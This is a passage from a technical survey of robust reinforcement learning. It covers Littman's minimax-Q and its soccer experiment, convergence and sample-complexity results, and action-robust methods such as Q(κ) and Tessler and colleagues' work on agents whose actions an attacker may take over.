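One table of Q-values therefore gives an optimal policy for each player. The opponent's policy limits every agent to at most V(s), but it may not be the most damaging attack on a particular agent.

### The linear program

The agent can find its best mixture with the same kind of linear program that solves rock, paper, scissors, using the Q-values as payoffs and v for the payoff it wants to guarantee:

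maximise v

subject to Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a,o) ≥ v for every o in O

Σ_a π(a|s) = 1, and π(a|s) ≥ 0 for every a in A

The solver returns the best mixture and the value of the state, v. It must allow v to be negative, since the agent loses on average in some states.

In the example on move order, where the payoffs are (3, 0) for action 1 and (1, 2) for action 2, the program returns v = 1.5 and a probability of 1/4 for action 1.

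### The algorithm line by line

Minimax-Q stores a value and a policy for each state, and a Q-value for each combination of state, agent action and opponent action. Littman's version works as follows.

1. Set every Q(s,a,o) and every V(s) to 1, make every π(a|s) equal to 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of agent actions, and set the learning rate α to 1.
2. In state s, with a small fixed probability, take an action uniformly at random. Otherwise draw one from π(·|s). The random actions make sure that the agent keeps trying everything.
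3. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Update one entry of the table: Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γV(s′) ].
5. Solve the linear program for state s with the updated entry, and store the resulting mixture as π(·|s).
6. Set V(s) to the payoff which that mixture guarantees, min_o Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a,o).
7. Multiply α by a number slightly below 1, and return to step 2 from state s′.

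Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 and lands in a state s′ whose Q-values are again the payoffs (3, 0) and (1, 2). The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the old estimate is 1. The next state is worth 1.5, so

Q(s,a,o) ← 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 0.9 + 0.135 = 1.035

If the agent valued the next state at the largest of these payoffs, 3, the new estimate would be 1.17. This would be right only if the opponent were helping. If the agent assumed that the opponent sees the agent's action before acting, it would value the next state at 1 and the new estimate would be 0.99.

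The opponent's actual behaviour during training affects the update only through its action o, which selects the Q-table entry to change. The linear program computes V(s′) for the opponent's most damaging reply, whether or not the opponent ever makes it. An agent can therefore learn an optimal defence by playing against a weak opponent, as long as that opponent tries each of its actions often enough in every state.

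Solving a linear program at every step, perhaps millions of times, takes a lot of computation. Littman calls this "somewhat problematic" and suggests solving the programs approximately, or using iterative methods that start from the previous solution, since each program differs little from the one before.

The table is also larger, with 10,000 entries per state when each side has 100 actions, against 100 for Q-learning. Ishibashi and colleagues reduce the number of states by merging those whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every pair of actions. They prove that the resulting policies are within 12ε/(1 − γ)³ of equilibrium, measured by the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. At γ = 0.9 that is 12,000ε, so the bound is useful only when ε is tiny. In their experiments, the policies came much closer to equilibrium than the bound guarantees, but they had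 to solve the full game first to know which states to merge.

Replacing the table with a neural network, as most deep adversarial training does, removes the need to list every state but loses the guarantee of convergence. The same is true of Q-learning.

### When the players take turns

If the opponent sees the agent's action before replying, the linear program disappears. A mixture π then earns

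Σ_a π(a|s) min_o Q(s,a,o)

This is an average of fixed numbers, one per action, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the action with the largest minimum, and V(s) is max_a min_o Q(s,a,o).

The algorithm changes only in steps 5 and 6, where the agent scans the Q-values for state s instead of solving a linear program. The opponent's best policy is equally simple, but it depends on the agent's action as well as the state. Lee writes it as μ(s,a) = argmin_o Q(s,a,o), the reply that minimises the Q-value for that state and action.

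In board games, players usually take turns, so the table can be even smaller. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, assign each state to the player who moves there and store Q(s,a) only for that player's actions. The value of a state is the maximum of its entries if the agent is to move and the minimum if the opponent is. Checkers, backgammon and Go therefore don't require linear programming.

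When the moves are simultaneous, the update that needs less computation still produces a safe policy, but the agent may give up a lot of reward. In the two-door example, this update values being outside at 0 and rates both doors as equally bad, although choosing between them by coin flip is worth 8.18.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small game of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, it stays where it is and the other player ends up with the ball. A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount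 factor is 0.9.

Standing where the ball carrier wants to go is thus a good defence. Littman shows a position in which a defender can block the ball carrier forever if the ball carrier always makes the same choice. The ball carrier can be sure of eventually getting an opening only if it chooses at random between standing still and moving south.

With 20 squares for one player, 19 for the other and two possible ball carriers, the game has 760 states. Minimax-Q needs 760 × 25 = 19,000 Q-values. Q-learning ignores the opponent's action, so it needs 760 × 5 = 3,800, each of which averages over the opponent's actions during training.

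Littman trained four policies for one million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each method, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against another learner using the same method. All four took a random action 20 per cent of the time, and the learning rate fell from 1 to 0.01 over the course of training.

He then froze the policies and tested them for 100,000 steps at a time against three kinds of opponent: the random player, a hand-built policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger, which was a new Q-learning agent trained to beat that particular policy. Q-learning suits this task because a challenger facing a frozen opponent has an ordinary MDP to solve. To imitate discounting, he gave every step of a test a 10 per cent chance of ending the game as a draw. The table gives the share of games each policy won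 among those that ended in a goal.

| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained against random player | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random player | Q-learning, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% of 6,500 | 99.3% of 7,200 | 99.4% of 11,300 | 99.5% of 8,600 |
| Hand-built policy | 48.1% of 4,300 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 76.3% of 3,300 |
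| Its own challenger | 35.0% of 4,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 | 0.0% of 5,500 | 0.0% of 1,200 |

The Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers because Q-learning learns a deterministic policy. Every deterministic offence in this game has a perfect defence, and the challengers found it within a million steps of training.

This was not visible in the first two rows, where the Q-learning policy that trained against itself had the highest winning percentage against both fixed opponents. Littman examined its play and found that its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built policy. The other Q-learning policy had settled on a strategy that worked badly against that opponent, and he expected the two policies' results to reverse against a slightly different opponent. Anyone judging a robustness claim should therefore ask whether the testers trained an attacker against the finished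 policy.

The two sides are symmetric and the ball starts with either player at random, so the value of the game at kick-off is 0. The minimax-Q policies should therefore have won half their games even against the best possible challenger, but they won fewer because they had not converged. A million training steps spread over 19,000 Q-table entries gives an average of about 53 updates per entry, and many positions came up less often. The policy trained against another minimax-Q learner did slightly better, which Littman attributes to practice in the parts of the game that matter against a strong player. With enough training, the choice of training opponent should make no difference.

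Winning percentages leave out draws, which exaggerates the gap between the minimax-Q policies and the Q-learning policy trained against itself. Each step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the game in a draw, so each test contained roughly 10,000 drawn games in addition to those that ended in a goal. Counting all games, the minimax-Q policies lost to their challengers by about 0.09 and 0.08 goals per game. The Q-learning policy trained against the random player lost by about 0.35, but the one trained against itself lost by only about 0.11, because it seldom conceded although it never scored. It was therefore nearly as robust as the minimax-Q policies by expected return, the measure the theory uses. All four figures may understate the losses, since a better-trained challenger could have won by more.

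Ishibashi and colleagues ran minimax-Q on the same 760-state game, also for a million steps and with the same decline in the learning rate. They tracked the duality gap, which is the largest difference in any state between what the agent could earn with a best response to the opponent's policy and what the agent's policy would earn against the opponent's best response. The gap is 0 only at an equilibrium, and in their run it approached 0. They also used Q-learning to find the best responses, so they may have missed some remaining weaknesses.

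### Playing safe against weak opponents

The first row of the soccer results also shows that minimax-Q's caution makes it win fewer games against a weak opponent. Against the random player, the Q-learning policy trained against that player won about 11,200 games in 100,000 steps, while the minimax-Q policy trained against the same player won about 6,500. Minimax-Q could not learn to exploit the random player's weakness, even over a million training steps, because every update assumes the opponent makes the best possible reply.

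This is a good objection to using minimax-Q when the others in the environment are not trying to stop the agent, such as pedestrians in a delivery robot's path. The objection is weaker when someone may study the agent and attack it. The policy that won 11,200 games against the random player lost to its challenger by 0.35 goals per game.

Some critics proposed avoiding the choice by letting the agent keep learning after deployment. If the agent relies on one action too often and the opponent begins to exploit this, the agent can adjust, so it may never need a random policy. Littman concedes that the sharp line between training and testing is artificial, but he still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is good on its own. He had already warned in his 1994 paper that an opponent can behave in a way that teaches a learning agent a poor policy and then exploit that policy, which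 cannot happen to an agent whose policy is fixed.

### Why the estimates converge

Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. The proof came from his work with Csaba Szepesvári, and it covers many other algorithms at the same time. Littman and Szepesvári define a generalised MDP by leaving open two operations in the Bellman equation:

V(s) = ⊗_a [ R(s,a) + γ ⊕_s′ V(s′) ]

The symbol ⊕ stands for any rule that summarises the values of the possible next states, and ⊗ for any rule that summarises the values of the actions. In an MDP, ⊕ is the average weighted by the transition probabilities and ⊗ is the maximum. In a zero-sum Markov game, the action a is a pair, with one action from each player, and ⊗ is the value of the matrix game. If ⊕ is the minimum over all next states with a positive probability, the agent treats the environment's randomness as an opponent and becomes averse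 to risk.

The theory requires both operations to be non-expansions, which means that they never magnify differences between their inputs. For ⊗ the condition reads

|⊗_a f(a) − ⊗_a g(a)| ≤ max_a |f(a) − g(a)|

The value of a matrix game passes this test. If no entry in the payoff table changes by more than d, the agent can keep its old mixture and its guaranteed payoff falls by at most d, so the value of the game cannot fall by more than d. Applying the same argument from the new table to the old one shows that the value cannot rise by more than d either. In the two-by-two example, raising the entry 3 to 3.2 raises the value only from 1.5 to about 1.52.

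When both operators are non-expansions, each round of updates is a contraction with rate γ, as in value iteration, so repeated updates of all states converge to a unique solution.

Minimax-Q updates one entry at a time, using a single random next state s′ and an estimate of its value, V(s′). Littman and Szepesvári prove that it still converges to the right values. For this, it is enough to show that the updates would average out to those values if V(s′) were already correct. An update with learning rate α removes a fraction α of the entry's old error, while errors in V(s′) add back at most γα times their size. Since γ is below 1, the errors shrink to zero. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, develop this reduction further and apply it to Q-learning for Markov games.

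With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 if:

- the next states follow the game's transition probabilities;
- the rewards average R(s,a,o) and have finite variance;
- the learning rates for each combination of state, agent action and opponent action have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

Littman's soccer experiment did not meet the last condition. He multiplied the learning rate by 0.9999954 at every step, so the learning rates would sum to only about 217,000 even in an endless run. A rate of 1/n for the nth update of each entry would meet the condition. The result of Ishibashi and colleagues suggests that Littman's faster decline can still work well in a run of fixed length.

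A designer can apply the theorem to a new kind of attacker by checking only that the corresponding ⊗ is a non-expansion. The maximum, the minimum, the median and fixed weighted averages of these are all non-expansions. Such averages arise when an attacker takes over the agent's actions with a fixed probability. A Boltzmann average, which weights each action by the exponential of its value, is not a non-expansion, so the proof does not cover algorithms that replace the linear program with this smoother rule to save computing time.

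Small errors in the Q-values can still make the policy noticeably weaker. If every entry is within e of its true value, the mixture from the linear program can lose up to 2e in a single step, up to e because the agent misjudges the value of that mixture and up to e because it misjudges the value of the best one. Over the whole game, the policy's guaranteed return can then fall short of V by up to 2e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.05 could lower the guaranteed return by 1 point in the worst case, as much as a goal is worth in Littman's game.

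### How much experience learning takes

Designers cannot use convergence in the limit to decide when to stop training. Lee bounds the expected error after k updates for a version with a constant learning rate α. He derives the bound for the turn-based game and states that it carries over to simultaneous moves with minor adjustments. The bound requires that every update use an independent sample, that every combination of state and actions have a positive chance of appearing, and that rewards and initial estimates lie between −1 and 1.

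Part of the error fades as training goes on, with a decay rate set by ρ = 1 − α d_min (1 − γ), where d_min is the probability of the rarest combination. The rest of the bound does not fade, because a constant learning rate never stops reacting to noise:

27 d_max N √α / ( d_min^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) )

N is the number of combinations and d_max is the probability of the most common one. Cutting α by a factor of 100 makes this term ten times smaller, but the fading part then takes about 100 times as long to fade. Ten times the accuracy therefore requires roughly 100 times the experience. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) gives the same relationship for a variant of the algorithm, where the number of samples needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε².

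The bound doesn't help in choosing how many updates to train for. For the soccer game, with all 19,000 combinations equally likely, the term above drops below 1 only if α is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Training would then take more than 10²⁵ updates, although Ishibashi and colleagues came close to an equilibrium in a million.

Other methods need fewer samples in theory. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study games that last H steps and in which the transition probabilities are also uncertain. For two players with A and O actions and S states, their algorithm finds a near-equilibrium from a number of samples that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

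H³ S (A + O) min{H, 1/R} / ε²

R measures how uncertain the transitions are. There is also a proof that no method can do substantially better. The number of samples depends on the sum of the action counts, whereas the table in minimax-Q grows with their product. With 100 actions on each side, the sum is 200 and the product is 10,000. The method needs a simulator that can produce a sample from any state and pair of actions.

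An agent that learns by playing a real opponent has no such simulator. Minimax-Q is then guaranteed to converge only if the opponent keeps trying every action in every state, which a hostile opponent has no reason to do. It might keep play within a small part of the game during training and move elsewhere once the agent's policy is frozen. Littman accepts this criticism of his experiment and considers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, much better. R-Max builds a model of the game from experience and assumes the highest possible reward wherever it has little data, which leads the agent to explore unfamiliar states. It never stops learning, and the number of steps in which it fails to play close to optimally is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. An opponent can delay some of these mistakes by keeping the agent away from part of the game, but it cannot push their total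 above that bound.

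## Attackers that take over the agent's own actions

An attacker that has broken into a delivery robot's controls can steer it, even where one wrong turn is disastrous, whereas a guard can only block the door it is heading for. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a learning rule for agents whose controls may be taken over in this way. The rule is meant for systems such as power grids and traffic networks, where one failed or hijacked component can bring down much of the rest, and it assumes that such events are rare. Unlike minimax-Q, which minimises over a separate opponent's actions, the paper defines an attack "to minimise over our own action space", meaning the agent's.

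### One table of Q-values for both players

At each step the attacker is in control with probability κ and the agent with probability 1 − κ. Whoever is in control picks one of the agent's actions. The agent picks the one with the highest Q-value and the attacker the one with the lowest, so before anyone knows who will be in control, a state is worth

V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a Q(s,a) + κ min_a Q(s,a)

Klima and colleagues put this value into the Q-learning update in place of the plain maximum and call the result Q(κ):

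Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γV(s′) ]

In the earlier Q-learning example, the best entry in the next state was 10, and the update raised the current entry from 4 to 7. If the worst entry there is −20 and κ is 0.1, the next state is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, and the current entry rises only to 5.65.

One Q-table is enough because an action earns the same reward and leads to the same next states whether the agent or the attacker chose it. Q(s, left), for example, is the value of turning left in state s for both of them. The attacker's policy doesn't have to be learned separately, because the attacker simply picks the action with the lowest value in each state.

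For the same reason, the agent can prepare for attacks without ever experiencing one. It needs to know how bad driving into a ditch is, and it can learn this by doing so itself while exploring, preferably in a simulator. The formula then accounts for the attacker. This is an advantage when takeovers are rare, because an agent that had to wait for them would see few in the states where they matter. The agent still has to try disastrous actions often enough to estimate their values.

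In exchange, the designer must assume a value for κ and an aim for the attacker, and attack-free training data cannot confirm either. Klima and colleagues allow for other assumptions with a more general formula, in which σ runs over a list of possible controllers and p(σ|s) is the probability that σ is in control in state s:

V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σ_a σ(a|s) Q(s,a)

The controller that takes over can represent a malfunction, if it picks actions uniformly at random, or an attacker with its own goal. An attacker that minimises the agent's return is the cautious choice, because a policy's return is at least as high against any other attacker that takes over with probability κ or less in each state.

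Klima and colleagues also modified Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. It values a state by averaging over the actions that the agent will really take there, including the random ones it takes to explore. Expected SARSA(κ) uses

V(s) = (1 − κ) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + κ min_a Q(s,a)

An agent that learns this way allows for its own random missteps as well as for the attacker.

### A short route and a safe route

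Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route of four moves or a safe route of eight. Each move lowers its return by 1, and there is no discounting. After the first move of the short route, the robot stands beside a drop, where a takeover lowers its return by 100 and ends the episode. Takeovers anywhere else do no harm.

Beside the drop, the agent's best action leads to the goal in three more moves, for a Q-value of −3, and the worst has a Q-value of −100. The short route is therefore worth

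−1 + (1 − κ)(−3) + κ(−100) = −4 − 97κ

The safe route is worth −8 for any κ. The two routes are worth the same at κ = 4/97, or about 4.1 per cent. The agent takes the short route below that value and the safe route above it.

The general formula can be rearranged to show the same trade-off in any state:

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − κ [ max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a) ]

The attack lowers a state's value by κ times the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. The agent cannot prevent a takeover, and being unpredictable does not protect it as it did in the two-door example, so it defends itself by avoiding states where that gap is large.

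Misjudging κ in either direction can lower the robot's return. If the true probability is 1 per cent and the designer assumes 5 per cent, the robot takes the safe route and earns −8 when it could have earned −4.97. If the true probability is 10 per cent and the designer assumes 1 per cent, the robot takes the short route and earns −13.7 when it could have earned −8.

κ is the probability of a takeover in each state, not an average over time. An attacker that takes over on about 2 per cent of all steps, but only beside the drop, is in control there about 8 per cent of the time, which makes the short route worth about −11.8. A designer who used the measured 2 per cent as κ would have expected −5.9 and sent the robot by the short route.

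### Convergence for fixed and vanishing κ

Klima and colleagues prove that, for any fixed κ, Q(κ) converges with probability 1 to the Q-values that are optimal under takeovers. The proof uses the theory behind minimax-Q, which applies because the weighted average is a non-expansion. It assumes the same conditions on rewards and learning rates as Q-learning. Expected SARSA(κ) also converges if the agent keeps exploring at a fixed rate. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it converges when exploration decays to zero.

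The other theorem covers a κ that shrinks to 0 during training. Q(κ) then converges to the ordinary Q-values, which assume no attacker. Expected SARSA(κ) does too, if its exploration dies out slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action. A designer could use such a schedule to make an agent careful early in training without changing its final policy.

In the proof, takeovers add an error of at most γκG to each update, where G is the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values in any state. By the same reasoning, if κ stays fixed, the ordinary values exceed the robust ones by at most γκG/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.01 and G = 100, this bound is 9.

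### The cliff and the puddles

Klima and colleagues tested both methods on two grid worlds. In the first, a standard exercise called cliff walking, an agent must get from a start to a goal on the far side of a cliff edge. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. In the second, puddle world, two agents steer a single robot between puddles that carry the same penalty as the cliff. One agent controls the robot's vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement.

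With two agents, the attacker can seize either one, and Klima and colleagues assume that it seizes at most one at a time:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s,a₁,a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s,a₁,a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q(s,a₁,a₂)

They describe the attacker as moving last, but "min max", read in the usual way, lets the uncompromised agent respond to the attacker's action. If the attacker does move last, the order should be "max min", and the printed formula can overestimate the value. The corrected version is also a non-expansion, so the convergence proof would still hold.

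The first experiment ran each method in three environments: one where the chosen action always happened, one where a random action replaced it 10 per cent of the time, and one where an attacker replaced it 10 per cent of the time. It compared the κ methods with Q-learning, Expected SARSA and plain SARSA, which updates from the single next action that the agent takes. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ methods earned more reward than all three, most clearly under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Expected SARSA came close, which is unsurprising because an agent that explores 10 per cent of the time and averages over that exploration already accounts for random takeovers.

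In a further experiment, each method trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced 50,000 test episodes with a takeover probability between 0.001 and 0.2 per state. The κ methods were given this probability in advance. In puddle world, Q(κ) did best throughout this range. Even at 0.001, it chose a path as long as Q-learning's but further from the puddles, because any positive κ breaks ties between equally short routes in favor of the safer one. In the cliff grid, the κ methods did no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA at some attack probabilities. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of paths in that grid that are both safe and short.

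They then tested the methods with a wrong κ, training with 0.1 and testing with a range of probabilities around it. The κ methods still beat the others in most cases. On the cliff, they performed about as well as SARSA, whose results varied widely between runs. A policy on a small grid changes only when κ crosses a threshold, such as the 4.1 per cent in the two-route example, so a moderate error in κ often makes no difference. The error can matter when κ is near a threshold or wrong by a factor of ten.

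All these experiments used γ = 1, but the proofs assume γ is below 1. The attacker always took the action with the lowest Q-value, which is the strongest possible attack against a fully trained Q(κ) agent with the right κ. Q-learning's Q-values don't account for later takeovers, so if the attacker used them to choose actions, a better-trained attacker might have hurt the Q-learning agent more.

### Why the agent need not randomise

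Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reached the same recursion from game theory. In their probabilistic action-robust MDP, the agent chooses an action a, the attacker chooses an action b from the same set, and b replaces a with probability κ. (They write α for κ.) This is a zero-sum Markov game with rewards and transition probabilities

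R(s,a,b) = (1 − κ) R(s,a) + κ R(s,b)

P(s′|s,a,b) = (1 − κ) P(s′|s,a) + κ P(s′|s,b)

The payoff in each state is therefore (1 − κ) Q(s,a) + κ Q(s,b), where the first term depends only on the agent's choice a and the second only on the attacker's choice b. The agent maximises the first term, the attacker minimises the second, and the resulting sum is the V(s) of Klima and colleagues.

Suppose that turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 2, and κ is 1/4. The payoffs are

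| | Attacker would turn left | Attacker would turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent turns left | 10 | 8 |
| Agent turns right | 4 | 2 |

Turning left raises the agent's payoff by 6 over turning right in both columns. If the attacker chooses right instead of left, the agent's payoff falls by 2 in both rows. Neither player has to guess what the other will do, as they would in rock, paper, scissors. The agent turns left, the attacker would turn right, and the value of the game is 8.

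Tessler and colleagues prove that this game always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and that the order of moves does not affect the value. An attacker therefore gains nothing by predicting the agent's random numbers or seeing its action before taking over. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for episodes of fixed length.

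The separate terms also make the game easier to solve when the designer knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Tessler and colleagues alternate between solving an ordinary MDP for the agent's best policy against the current attacker and moving the attacker's policy a fraction η of the way toward the action that looks most damaging one step ahead. In a general Markov game, the attacker's step would require solving a matrix game in every state. Each round of their method shrinks the largest error in the values to at most 1 − η + γη times its former size. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.9 for a full step and 0.99 for η = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues expect small steps to be less sensitive to errors, but they have not analysed this.

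### Blending the two actions

Many robots have continuous actions, such as the torque applied to a joint, and a disturbance may push the torque off target without replacing it. In the noisy action-robust MDP of Tessler and colleagues, the environment always executes a blend of the agent's action a and the attacker's action b, (1 − α)a + αb, where α is the attacker's strength rather than a probability. Tessler and colleagues compare takeovers to sudden shoves, and blending to a constant force such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

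With blending, the agent may have to randomise. Take a single state, actions between −1 and 1, α = 1/2, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action:

R = ((a + b)/2)²

If the agent chooses any action a with certainty, an attacker that expects it plays b = −a, and the reward is 0. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward is

½ ((1 + b)/2)² + ½ ((−1 + b)/2)² = (1 + b²)/4

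The attacker can do no better than b = 0, so the agent secures a reward of 1/4. This result holds only if the attacker must choose b before seeing a. An attacker that sees a first can again hold the reward to 0.

The payoff no longer splits into two terms, because the square of a sum contains a product of a and b. If the reward were a linear function of the executed action, blending would give the same payoffs as a takeover with probability α. Randomising does not help if the Q-value is a concave function of the executed action, as when the robot should keep its steering near the centre, because the agent can replace any mixture with its average action and do at least as well against every b. Randomising can help when two opposite actions are good and the one between them is bad, as when the robot can swerve left or right around a post.

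The difference is smaller against a weaker attacker. At α = 0.1, the best deterministic action in this example secures 0.64, and the even mixture secures 0.81.

### Tests on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks to control robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. They extended DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate Q-values. Their version adds a third network for the attacker. All the policies are deterministic, which is optimal for takeovers but may not be for blending. They describe their method as a heuristic because the convergence proof does not cover neural networks.

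They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot. With takeovers, performance was best at a probability between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. They found no clear pattern with blending, and small changes in the settings could alter the results radically. They chose 0.1 for both and used the same settings on the other robots.

In most tasks both versions beat ordinary DDPG, including when nothing disturbed the robot. Tessler and colleagues suggest that training against an attacker works as regularisation, keeping the policy from fitting the training conditions too closely. The disturbances in these tests were random actions and changes in the robot's mass, so the results support a claim about robustness to changed conditions. They are much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker trained against the finished policy, which was the test that exposed Q-learning's weakness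 in Littman's soccer game.

The takeover version did worse than ordinary DDPG on a pole-balancing task. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been too strong for the agent to ever learn to balance, or that settings tuned on Hopper do not suit every task.

They also trained agents with the robust update but without interference from the attacker. Blending kept most of its benefit, but the takeover version needed both the robust update and real interference to improve on DDPG. Klima and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did well without attacks during training. One likely reason for the difference is that a table for a small grid eventually contains good estimates for every action, while a neural network is unreliable in situations the agent seldom visits, such as those just after a takeover.

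In another test, Tessler and colleagues updated the attacker more often than the agent. In theory, this should give the same result for takeovers, because the order of maximising and minimising does not matter, but performance fell. This may be because the agent received fewer updates. They also suggest that a quickly trained attacker may have driven the agent into a poor solution.

### Robust Markov decision processes

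Takeovers are a special case of an older idea. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition and reward functions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst member of that set. For a vehicle, the set might contain one model for each mass that it could have. Tessler and colleagues show that letting the attacker choose b amounts to letting it choose a model from the set

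P̃(s′|s,a) = (1 − κ) P(s′|s,a) + κ Σ_b μ(b|s) P(s′|s,b)

with the rewards mixed in the same way and μ ranging over all the attacker's policies. In the two-route example, the worst model is one where a step forward beside the drop becomes a fall with probability κ.

This set is rectangular, meaning the attacker's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, so the designer can solve the problem one state at a time, as in value iteration. A limit on the total number of takeovers would break this property unless the state included a count of them.

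Tessler and colleagues see a major advantage in having the designer supply only one number instead of a whole set of models. But they acknowledge that the policy is not robust to every disturbance. A broken wheel or a new wall may have effects that none of the agent's actions could produce.

Other uncertainty sets cover more of these. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) cites versions of Q-learning for sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of a reference model. The distance is either the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The designer has to choose a reference model and a distance, and both are harder to interpret than the chance of losing control.

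Liu and colleagues relate takeovers to one such distance, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A takeover with probability κ changes the agent's action distribution by at most κ in this distance. If the policy is deterministic, any change of at most κ also amounts to a takeover with probability κ. The optimal policy therefore has the same guarantee against every attacker that can shift the action distribution by up to κ.

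### Earlier worst-case criteria

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, took the worst case much more literally. He argued that a good average can be a treacherous guide and proposed Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), a counterpart to Q-learning that finds policies with the lowest worst-case total discounted cost. With c as the cost of a step, the update is

Q(s,a) ← max{ Q(s,a), c + γ min_a′ Q(s′,a′) }

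Because Heger works in costs, the signs are the reverse of those in Q(κ). The minimum is the agent's best choice in the next state, and the maximum is bad luck. An entry changes only when an outcome turns out worse than any the agent has seen before, and it never comes down again, so the estimates have to start low. In terms of rewards, the values satisfy

Q(s,a) = min_s′ [ R(s,a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

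where the minimum covers every next state with a positive probability. The agent keeps control of all its actions, and the environment always produces the worst outcome it can.

Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *SQT*, interpret the update differently. They write it with an "immediate cost" but call the minimum over actions pessimistic, which would be correct only if the update used rewards. Heger's own summary refers to minimising cost, so the minimum represents the agent's choice of action.

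Heger's criterion ignores how likely an outcome is. If the environment had a one-in-a-million chance of throwing the robot off the short route, his agent would value that route at −101 and take the safe one, whereas Q(κ) switches to the safe route only when the probability reaches 4.1 per cent. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls such worst-case criteria "typically too restrictive". They suit a designer who cannot accept the loss at any probability.

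Chris Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, from 2003, lies between Heger's caution and ordinary Q-learning. As Soffair and colleagues give it, the next state is worth

(1 − β) max_a Q(s′,a) + β min_a Q(s′,a)

This is the Q(κ) formula with β in place of κ. Klima and colleagues call the two methods comparable but present theirs as more general, because it allows for other controllers, state-dependent probabilities and several agents. They also interpret the parameter as the probability of a takeover, which a designer may be able to estimate, rather than as a degree of pessimism.

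In Gaskett's method with β = 1, the attacker chooses every action after the current one, whereas Heger's agent continues to choose its own. Soffair and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent, but this follows from how they read the signs.

Three different algorithms have easily confused names. Soffair and colleagues call Heger's algorithm MiniMax Q-learning, but it is not Littman's minimax-Q. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (Lee and Lee, 2023) introduced a third, minmax Q-learning, which keeps several estimates of each Q-value and minimises over them to correct Q-learning's tendency to overestimate. The opponent in its theory does not affect the environment.

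### Newer methods

Klima and colleagues proved that Q(κ) converges but not how fast. Liu and colleagues proved a convergence rate for another algorithm, ARRLC, in tasks with episodes of fixed length and finitely many states and actions. ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each value. During training, the agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, but with probability κ a simulated attacker replaces it with the action that has the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the difference between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy is from the best one, so the designer can tell when to stop training.

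For a small error ε, the number of episodes it needs grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

S A H³ / ε²

No algorithm can improve on this even when κ is 0, so preparing for takeovers requires essentially no more experience than learning an ordinary MDP. Liu and colleagues compare this with Nash-VI, an algorithm for general zero-sum Markov games, which needs A times as many episodes if the attacker also has A actions. In their experiments, ARRLC also converged much faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. ARRLC's guarantee assumes that the agent stores its values in a table and trains in a simulator, where takeovers do no real damage.

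Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, deal with continuous actions and an attacker that acts at every step but can shift each component of the action by at most ε. Training a separate attacker network takes extra experience, so they put the worst shift δ directly into the update for a policy π:

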